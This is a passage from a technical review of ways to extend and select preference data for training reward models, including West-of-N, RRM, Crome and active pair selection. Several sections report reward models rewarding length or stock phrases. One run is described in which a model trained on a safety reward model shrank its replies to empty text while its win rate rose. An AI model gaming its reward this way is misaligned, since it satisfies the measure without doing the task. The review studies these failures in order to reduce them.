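The proof assumes that for every prompt there is some pair on which people would always agree, so the true probability for that pair is 1. The first model is off by at most ε, so it gives this pair a probability of at least 1 − ε. The chosen pair has the highest predicted probability, so its prediction is also at least 1 − ε, and its true probability is at least 1 − 2ε.

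With an ε of 0.05, at least 90% of the labels would be correct. But ε is the error on the worst pair, not the average pair. If the model is certain about even one pair and only 40% of people agree with it, ε is at least 0.6 and the guarantee is useless. The first models in these tests predicted between 67% and 73% of human judgements, so they probably made some errors of that size.

Searching for the most confident prediction also tends to find the model's worst mistakes. If the first model has learned to reward length, the "best" of 64 answers will often be a long one, and the new pairs will teach the final model to reward length more. The robot that learned to pick up red boxes had the same problem. Pace and colleagues expected to see this effect as they increased the number of answers, but the results were still improving at 64. The gains were smaller where the first model was less accurate,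 as with judgements of how helpful a chatbot was.

### What such pairs teach a reward model

The drawback of the safer labels is that the reward model trains on almost no middling answers. With 64 answers, the best one comes from the top 5% about 96% of the time. The chance that it falls below the top quarter is about one in 100 million.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from pairs of this kind. They assume that whoever picks the best answer never errs. In the simplest case, the rejected answer is a separate random draw. Let F be the share of the language model's answers that are no better than a given answer. If no single answer is very likely, their result simplifies to

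score of A − score of B = (N − 1) · log(F of A / F of B)

where N is the number of answers from which the best is chosen. The learned scores therefore put the answers in the right order. But the gaps between them depend on N, which the developer chooses. Suppose A is better than 90% of answers and B is better than 45%. With N = 2, the gap is 0.69, and the model gives A a 67% chance of winning. With N = 16, the gap is 10.4 and A is practically certain to win, although nobody's preference has become any stronger. The exact formula doesn't hold when both answers come from the same pool, as in West-of-N, but Pukdee and colleagues prove that the result comes close to a similar one as N grows.

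Wide gaps, or margins, between answers make their order easier to learn from few pairs. But a larger N also makes the comparisons less connected, because nearly every pair joins a top answer to a bottom one and few connect the answers in between.

They conclude that a developer should use a large N with few labels and a small N with many. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. In a test on prompts from UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but the smaller set needed twice as many generated answers (32,768 against 16,384). A small N never became more accurate than a large one in that test.

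Whether the larger N saves human work depends on how people pick the best answer. Pukdee and colleagues estimate that this takes about log₂ N pairwise comparisons, or 4 for 16 answers, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which needs 15 comparisons in total. The 2,048 pairs would then need 30,720 judgements, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs need. A large N saves human judgements only if a person can pick the best of 16 at a glance, which may be possible with pictures but is unlikely with essays, or if a model picks instead, as an existing reward model did in this test.

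Accuracy also depends on which answers go into the pool. The gap between two answers grows faster with N if the language model often writes answers whose quality lies between them. For a safety dataset, Pukdee and colleagues found that including more low-scoring answers improved accuracy, while including more high-scoring ones reduced it. They attribute this to mediocre answers filling the space between harmful and acceptable ones. For school mathematics, extra top-scoring answers also reduced accuracy, since the useful distinction was between a correct solution and a plausible wrong one.

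### Answers under the wrong prompt

West-of-N can't correct a reward model that has learned to reward length, but RRM, short for robust reward model, aims to. Suppose people have judged answers to two questions:

- To "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?", they prefer "Ten minutes, then cool it in cold water" to "Four minutes".
- To "What is the capital of Australia?", they prefer "Canberra, which replaced Melbourne in 1927" to "Canberra".

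The longer answer wins both times, so a reward model can fit both judgements by counting words. In the training data for *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time.

Their method adds pairs in which the answers don't fit the question. An answer that belongs to the question beats one that doesn't, and two answers that don't belong tie. Under the egg question, this gives pairs such as these:

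| First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes, then cool it in cold water | Four minutes | First wins (human judgement) |
| Four minutes | Canberra, which replaced Melbourne in 1927 | First wins |
| Canberra, which replaced Melbourne in 1927 | Canberra | Tie |

In the second row, a short answer beats a long one, and in the third, the long answer gains nothing from its length. A model that judged answers by word count would get both rows wrong, so training pushes it to use the question.

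For every judged pair, the program draws two other judged pairs at random. The six answers form 15 pairs under the original prompt. People have already judged one of these, so each judgement yields 14 extra pairs. In eight of them, only one answer was written for the prompt, and that answer is preferred. In the other six, neither answer was, so they count as ties. Many of the extra pairs are too easy to be useful, so the researchers ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set grew from about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

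The rule assumes that even the losing answer is an acceptable reply to its own prompt. That can fail when the prompt asks for something dangerous. If both judged answers give instructions, a refusal taken from another prompt would be the better reply, but the rule labels it as worse. On RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer, accuracy on safety questions still rose from 78.5% to 83.9%, and average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, and Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that length and format mislead a reward model less in mathematics and code.

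The language models trained with RRM also wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval-2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, they improved from 7.27 to 8.31. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge. ODIN, an earlier method that only separates length from quality, reached 48.3% and 8.39 in the same tests, so length probably accounts for most of the improvement.

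RRM can also reduce biases that nobody has listed in advance. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They then added the phrase at random to new answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The ordinary reward model picked answers with the phrase more often than RRM did.

### Editing one quality at a time

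RRM teaches that an answer must fit its question, but it can't show which of two fitting answers is more accurate. Crome tries to do so with edited answers, much as PRIMT does with edited robot trajectories. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists five qualities that matter, such as accuracy or clarity.
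2. It rewrites an answer so that one of these qualities gets better or worse and the rest changes as little as possible. The better version wins the new pair.
3. A program places pairs of original or edited answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.

In the egg example, Gemini could make the good answer less accurate by changing it to "Four minutes, then cool it in cold water." The original wins this pair, and both answers have the same number of words, so the model can only fit the label by using the cooking time. Gemini could also make the short answer more complete by adding the advice about cold water. The better answer is then longer, which might again teach the model to reward length. The third step counters this by putting the same two answers under the question about Australia, where they tie, so the extra words alone earn no reward.

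After filtering, the training set was about 3.5 times its original size of 60,000 pairs. The table compares three reward models that Srivastava and colleagues trained from the same 9-billion-parameter language model. reWordBench contains RewardBench questions with changes that should make no difference, such as paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. Its creators hadn't released it, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description.

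| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| – Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| – Hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| – Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| – Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

Crome did best on both benchmarks but slightly worst on new pairs from the dataset it learned from. The raters of that dataset may have partly rewarded length or format, in which case a model that ignores both would agree with them less often. RRM gained on reasoning and lost on safety, the reverse of the results in its own paper. The two tests used different training data, so RRM's effect on any one kind of question is hard to predict.

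Both kinds of added pair contributed, and edited pairs alone gave lower accuracy than edited pairs with ties. When the researchers replaced Gemini with a weaker editor, Gemma-3-27B, Crome still beat the other two methods, but its lead over the ordinary reward model shrank by about a third on each benchmark. They take the remaining lead as evidence that the method doesn't merely pass on the editor's knowledge, though the reduction suggests that part of the gain does come from that knowledge.

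### A small dataset with human tests

In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) tested edited pairs on new human preferences. They wanted a reward model that could tell a good reply to a pupil's mistake from a poor one. People had already rated tutors' replies on eight qualities, such as whether the reply locates the mistake or gives away the answer. The researchers made 2,979 training pairs by adding up these ratings, using weights they had guessed.

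Four people with degrees in computing then compared pairs of replies directly, and their choices didn't always match the weights. In one case, a reply that explained the order of operations had the higher rating, but the judges preferred "Great try! What was your first step?" because it led the pupil to think. The group used such comparisons to list what matters in a reply, and Claude Sonnet 4 edited replies to be better or worse on each point, producing 11,346 synthetic pairs. The test set had 414 pairs. People compared 337 of them, and the researchers inferred the other 77 by transitivity.

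| Training data | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 2B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ratings | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Synthetic pairs | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| Both | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Weighted ratings and edits that better locate the mistake | 74% | 70% | 70% |

The column headings give each model's size in billions of parameters. The synthetic pairs worked about as well as the human ratings, but adding all of them to the ratings hardly helped. For the smallest model, adding 833 pairs of one kind helped more than adding all 11,346. However, Petukhova and Kochmar tried the ratings with each of up to 15 groups of synthetic pairs and compared the results on the same test set. Picking the best of that many results usually overstates the gain. The smallest model's gain from 68% to 74% amounts to about 25 test pairs, and the larger models gained a point at most.

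Two people checked samples of the synthetic pairs and agreed with 97% and 92% of the labels. When language models instead judged natural pairs of replies, they matched people at most 67% of the time. Edited pairs are easy to label because one version was deliberately made worse. But training on thousands of these pairs improved the reward models little, so accurate labels don't guarantee that the pairs will be useful for training.

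### Whose preferences are in the labels?

If people had made the opposite choice in every comparison, the first model in West-of-N would learn the opposite preferences and most of the new labels would flip. These labels therefore do stretch human judgements, including their errors. RRM's extra labels would stay the same, because they depend only on which answer belongs to which prompt. They add an assumption that helps the model interpret the judgements. Crome's edited pairs would also stay the same, because they depend on what Gemini treats as more accurate or clearer. In those pairs and in the tutor edits, a machine's assessment of quality replaces the human one, although people drew up the list of qualities for the tutor edits.

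The distinction is easy to miss because some datasets have misleading descriptions. Srivastava and colleagues call UltraFeedback, the dataset Crome started from, human preference data, but GPT-4 rated its answers, as Pace and colleagues state. The Crome results therefore show that Gemini's edits can improve on GPT-4's labels, but not how much they would add to human labels. UltraFeedback also supplied 340,025 of the roughly 796,000 examples (43%) in the collections behind RRM's training set.

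Human judgements may not be necessary to start with. Pace and colleagues also tried West-of-N with a first model trained on the choices of another language model, PaLM 2. The answers selected this way did about as well as those selected by a reward model that started from human judgements. But the comparison relied on automatic judges, and the researchers note that GPT-4 may be biased towards models trained on machine preferences.

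### Human and synthetic pairs for the same money

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent equal sums on human and synthetic preference data. They put a human judgement at $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. For the synthetic data, one language model wrote the prompts and answers, and another voted 32 times on each pair. This cost about one cent per pair for chatbot answers and two cents for summaries. At these prices, $400 buys 307 human-judged pairs or about 39,000 synthetic pairs of chatbot answers.

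The researchers trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. On both tasks, synthetic data brought most of its benefit by the time the budget reached $200 to $400. Spending more helped little or made the results worse. When the budget rose to $1,000, one model's win rate for helpfulness fell from 88% to 79%, and the model stopped mid-sentence more often.

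Results with human data improved slowly but kept improving. On helpfulness, they overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models at a budget of $13,000. Banerjee and colleagues describe this as roughly a hundred times what the synthetic data needed, but the synthetic data needed $200 to $400, which makes the ratio 33 to 65. They tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up at a lower budget.

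On summaries, models trained on human data never did as well as those trained on synthetic data. One model reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Another model's win rate fell from 41% without training to 20% after 230 human pairs, and had reached only 53% after 12,000 pairs, which cost $15,600.

The source of the human data also mattered. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes left all three models worse than no training, whereas comparisons by instructed annotators helped. On a $13,000 budget, mixing human and synthetic pairs did no better than using the better of the two alone. A mixture helped in West-of-N, but there the new labels came from a model of the same people's judgements. Banerjee and colleagues compared human labels with a synthetic replacement and didn't try to stretch the human labels. Nobody seems to have tested West-of-N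 or RRM with $400 of human judgements, and 307 judgements may be too few to train a reliable first model.

All the win rates come from judgements by a language model, gpt-oss-20b, which may have favoured answers in the style of other language models. To check its judgements, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with the model 72% and 76% of the time, and with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with the model 78% and 66% of the time, but with each other only 60% of the time. The sample is small, and both researchers had a stake in the study.

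They also followed the same instructions as the model, so the check can't reveal a bias in those instructions. For summaries, the instructions were to put brevity and clean formatting before coverage and accuracy, and to give no credit for sounding human. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 213 for models trained on human data. Some of the longer summaries may have rambled, but readers who wanted more detail might have narrowed the gap, and the study didn't include any.

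## Does choosing the next comparison beat choosing at random?

West-of-N, RRM and Crome make extra pairs after people have given their answers. A developer can also get more from each answer by asking better questions. Root comparison does this with a fixed rule, comparing every new segment with the best one so far. In active learning, a program asks the question it estimates the model would learn most from. A Google DeepMind method that combined active learning with continual training needed less than a tenth as many choices as standard training, but another group found that random pairs usually did as well as selected ones, or better. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests used different baselines and rules for picking questions.

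### How much one judgement can teach

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by multiplying one feature, such as its accuracy, by a weight that the model has to learn. Fisher information measures how precisely a judgement determines that weight. Liu and colleagues give the formula for the Bradley-Terry model, which for a single feature is

information = p · (1 − p) · (feature difference)²

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers the first answer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. For the same feature difference, 100 judgements with p at 0.5 determine the weight as precisely as about 278 with p at 0.9, or 2,500 with p at 0.99.

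This seems to favour toss-ups, except those between nearly identical answers, which teach the model almost nothing because their features barely differ. The table shows both effects together when the true weight is 1.

| Feature difference | Chance that the better answer wins | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
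| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

In this example, the most informative pair is one in which the better answer wins 92% of the time. A fairly clear pair can therefore be more informative than a close one, if the two answers differ enough.

Real reward models have thousands of features, so a good set of questions also has to cover many kinds of difference. A common method, D-optimal design, chooses pairs that reduce the overall uncertainty about the weights. The formula depends on p, which nobody knows in advance, so the program has to use the current model's estimate.

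### Doubt that more data can remove

A prediction of 50% can mean that people are evenly split, as they might be over two good jokes, or that the model has seen too few similar pairs to tell. More judgements would help if the model lacks data, but a real split would stay at 50% however many people answered.

An ensemble, which is a group of models trained on the same judgements, can distinguish the two cases, but a single model's prediction can't. Suppose all 100 models in an ensemble predict 50% for a pair of jokes, but for a pair of medical answers, 50 predict 90% and 50 predict 10%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but the standard deviation is zero for the jokes and 40 percentage points for the medical answers. A judgement on the medical answers would make half of the models nine times as plausible as the other half, whereas a judgement on the jokes wouldn't favour any model.

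The models agree where they have plenty of data because training pushes them all towards the same prediction, even if that prediction is 50%. On unfamiliar pairs, training hasn't corrected the differences that come from their random starting weights.

Models that agree can still be wrong, since they can all learn to reward the colour of a box instead of its size. Asking about pairs on which the models disagree doesn't always help either. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs this way in 2017, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) points out that it made results worse on some tasks.

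### Fewer than 20,000 choices instead of 200,000

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, carried out the Google DeepMind test. They trained a version of Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters, by repeating four steps:

1. The language model writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of answers to a prompt, an ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the winner. The networks share the main body of the reward model.
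3. The program selects the pair with the greatest variance in these predictions and asks for a choice.
4. After 64 choices, one for each prompt, it updates the reward model and then the language model.

Each member of the ensemble adds the outputs of a fixed random network and a trainable one. To fit the choices, the trainable network must correct for the random one, but it learns to do this only for answers like those in the data. The members' predictions therefore still differ on unfamiliar answers. Together, these networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

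One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a choice between them would show the model which reading was right.

The standard method, offline RLHF, collects all its choices before training starts, using answers from the original model. The new method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the results offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. At $1.30 a choice, the price Banerjee and colleagues assumed, that would cut the cost from $260,000 to less than $26,000.

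All of these choices came from a simulator rather than people. The simulator was a reward model trained on real human feedback and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model. It chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which matched the assumption built into the model learning from it. The same simulator was also used to calculate the win rates on 1,000 new prompts. The test shows that the method learns this simulator's preferences quickly, but people may be less consistent.

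They are also slower, because each round has to wait for the one before. Twenty thousand choices in batches of 64 take 313 rounds. If people needed an hour per batch, they would take 13 days of continuous work, however many judges were available.

### Learning online and choosing pairs

Only part of the tenfold saving comes from choosing better pairs. Asghari and colleagues also tested an online version that updates both models after every 64 choices but picks the two answers to compare at random from the 16. They report that updating online and choosing the pairs each brought a large gain, but they show the win rates only as curves and don't state how many choices each change saved.

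The online and offline versions differ in their training pairs as well as their timing. The online version trains the language model on the pair it asked about and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers, while the offline version uses one random pair per prompt. West-of-N uses extreme answers in a similar way, but to train a reward model.

Another difference is that Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal for an answer. That signal is the answer's predicted chance of beating another answer, minus a half. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse, and the nudge prevented this without slowing learning.

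The comparison between random and chosen pairs is cleaner, but the version that chooses pairs also replaces the reward model's simple last layer with a small network. Asghari and colleagues report that this change didn't help the other versions.

They also project that a million choices with their method would match a billion with offline training, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. For each method, they fitted a curve of the form

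win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n / a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices and the fit determines a and b. The training set had 200,000 prompts with one choice each, so the offline curve has to extend 5,000 times beyond the data. The projection is also sensitive to b. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If it were 1.8 times as large, the gain would be about 230. Earlier studies of active selection reported savings of two to five times, according to Asghari and colleagues.

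### When random pairs did as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using about 10,000 prompts in each setting. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. An answer's score measures how much more probable it has become since DPO began. The models wrote new answers throughout training, and automatic judges compared them.

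The selection rule first kept the prompts for which the model's answers were least predictable, then chose the pairs with the largest difference in score. The model already predicts a clear winner in these pairs, so it learns much only when the judge disagrees.

Oh and colleagues ran each setting three times. Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all six in which a version of GPT-5 was the judge. The table shows some of the largest differences in both directions, along with the result for the 7-billion-parameter model with the full GPT-5 as judge. The win rate is against the same model before DPO. The last two columns show the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

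| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 93% | 72% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| General, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| General, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
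| General, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 43% | 62% | −9.4 | −9.5 |

Large drops in accuracy are a sign that training has collapsed. In one run with Beaver, a reward model for safety, Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 206 characters until all 16 sampled replies were empty. The win rate still rose above 70%, presumably because an empty reply can't be harmful.

Oh and colleagues found the clearest benefit of selection in settings like this. On harmlessness, average accuracy fell by more than five points in four of the 12 settings with random pairs and in none with selected pairs. But the evidence is thin, since the average and spread for Gemma with Beaver are consistent with only one of three runs collapsing. On general instructions, accuracy fell by more than five points in three of the nine settings with each method, so selection didn't reliably prevent collapse.

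Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model also took 20 times as long with selection, 181 seconds instead of 9. This is a serious drawback when the judge is a fast program, but it matters much less when the judge is a person. If a person spent a minute on each of 64 judgements, a cycle would take over an hour, and selection would add less than three minutes.

### Clear differences or close calls?

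Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several on the same prompts. Thirty language models from 12 families answered each prompt, each rule was used to choose two of the answers, and a language model judged them. The researchers then used each rule's set of about 60,000 pairs to train a reward model and, separately, a language model with DPO.

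The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points. The DPO column is an average over four benchmarks, and the last column is accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models.

| Rule | Pair it chooses | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | Two answers that could each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
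| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst answer | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small Qwen model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

For DPO, choosing the most uncertain pairs was clearly worse than choosing at random. For reward models, it was 1.9 points better, just below the two-point difference that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. The two rules they introduced, DRTS and DeltaUCB, aim to select pairs with large differences in quality, and both beat random selection for DPO and reward models. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full set without active selection.

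DeltaQwen did best with DPO, although it uses no judgements and always treats the 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's. On common tasks, DPO may mostly need a good answer paired with a bad one, which doesn't always require a judge. But reward models trained on these pairs did far worse than those trained on random pairs, and DeltaQwen also did poorly with two alternatives to DPO.

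A likely reason for the difference between the columns is that a DPO pair both shows what the judge prefers and supplies the text that the model learns to write more or less often. If both answers are good, DPO still lowers the probability of one relative to the other. A reward model only has to learn how to score them.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour close calls, because their goal is to predict the winner of every pair correctly. They put a confidence interval around each difference in score. An interval of 3 ± 2 is wide, but all of it is above zero, so the winner is already clear. An interval of 0.2 ± 0.8 is narrower but leaves the winner in doubt. Their rule chooses the pair with the largest value of

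half-width of the interval − size of the estimated difference

This gives −1 for the wide interval and 0.6 for the narrow one, so the program asks about the narrow one.

Suppose there are d separate pairs, all with clear differences except one, whose true difference is a small ε. Zhao and Jun prove that the number of judgements needed grows like d/ε² for a rule based on width alone, because it keeps selecting every pair. With their rule, the number grows like d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, these expressions are 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

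They tested the rule on existing human judgements, with 50 runs per method. They trained only the last layer of the reward model, on top of a fixed language model, in batches of 50 judgements. The model trained with their rule predicted held-out judgements more accurately than models trained with random selection or four other rules. It also picked better answers from sets of eight, according to two automatic judges, although some differences were small enough to be due to chance.

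In their simulation, a program that always chose the pair whose prediction was closest to 50% ended up with confident predictions for fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection. There were 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and the hard pairs all involved the same additional kind of difference. The program used most of its judgements on the hard pairs, so it learned little about the other kinds of difference.

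Cercola and colleagues tested a measure of uncertainty that needs less computation than a large ensemble. Their method trains one reward model and then calculates how far the about 512 parameters in its last layer could change while still fitting the judgements well. It chooses one answer that may be the best and then a rival to compare it with. The rival can be another strong answer, the answer whose chance of losing to the first is most uncertain, or a compromise between these two criteria.

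The experiments used a language model with only 70 million parameters and an automatic judge. After 1,400 judgements, the reward model predicted 59.7% of new choices correctly with the best setting, compared with 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 judgements, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but from a single run. Choosing strong rivals worked best in that run, while choosing the most uncertain rivals gave 58.7%. Picking the best of five settings from the test results probably overstates the gain, but all five beat random pairs after both 1,400 and 3,500 judgements.

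### Why the results differ

The tenfold saving at Google DeepMind is relative to offline training, while Oh and colleagues used random pairs from online training as their baseline. That baseline therefore already had much of the advantage of fresh answers. The closest match to it in the Google DeepMind test is the online version with random pairs, and that version's advantage over offline training is part of the tenfold saving.

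The selection rules also used different criteria. Asghari and colleagues measured disagreement within an ensemble of 100 networks. Oh and colleagues measured how unpredictable the answers were and how far apart their scores were, but didn't estimate how reliable those scores were. A poor result for the rule Oh and colleagues used therefore doesn't show that an ensemble would fail.

How the language model is trained also matters. Asghari and colleagues asked about uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then used its scores to find other pairs for training the language model. DPO instead trains the language model on the same pairs that the judge sees. When Asghari and colleagues trained online without a reward model, the results were only somewhat better than with offline training.

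The number and variety of available answers may explain why looking for large differences worked for Melikidze and colleagues but not for Oh and colleagues. Thirty models of very different sizes will usually produce some answers that are clearly better than others. Several answers from one small model may all be about equally good, in which case the largest predicted difference could be mostly error.

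Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to widen the range of answers the model writes instead of selecting among them. They add a bonus to DPO that is larger for pairs unlike those already compared, so the model keeps exploring unfamiliar kinds of answer.

The two studies also used different judges and budgets. Random pairs did better in every comparison under GPT-5 judges but worse in all three under Beaver, so the ranking of two methods can depend on the judge. Oh and colleagues used a smaller budget than the 200,000 choices in the Google DeepMind test, where the advantage over offline training grew with the amount of data. Neither group tested the other's selection rule in its own system, which would be the most direct way to settle the question.

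### Questions people can answer

The Fisher formula assumes every judgement takes the same effort, but people may take longer over close comparisons and answer them less consistently. If one question takes twice as long as another, it has to provide at least twice as much information to be worth asking instead.

Choosing the right judge can matter as much as choosing the right pair, and Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose both together. In the model that multiplies score differences by a judge's reliability β, the information from a comparison includes a factor of β², so on a pair with equal scores, a judge with half the reliability provides a quarter of the information.

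Ni and colleagues designed SENIOR to choose robot clips that are easy to tell apart. It samples pairs at random and keeps the 30% with the most movement, since a person can learn little from an arm that hardly moves. It then narrows these to the pairs whose two clips differ most in their main direction of movement. It doesn't estimate the reward model's uncertainty.

SENIOR was tested on six simulated arm tasks, with 250 or 1,000 judgements and five runs per task. Adding it to Meta-Reward-Net, which on its own chose pairs by ensemble disagreement, raised the average success rate from 54% to 97%. The claim that SENIOR needs a quarter as many judgements is based on a door-locking task, where it succeeded nearly every time with 250 judgements while the other methods needed at least 1,000.

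Part of the gain came from a separate change that rewards the agent for exploring states that are common in the judged clips but it has rarely visited. In Ni and colleagues' tests, each change alone improved on Meta-Reward-Net, and the two together worked best.

A scripted judge gave all the answers, and it compares nearly identical clips as accurately as very different ones. Clips with more movement may still have helped by giving the reward model more varied states to learn from. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, SENIOR's selection rule did much worse, so clearer pairs could be valuable if they help people avoid mistakes. Testing this would require people to judge both SENIOR's pairs and random ones.
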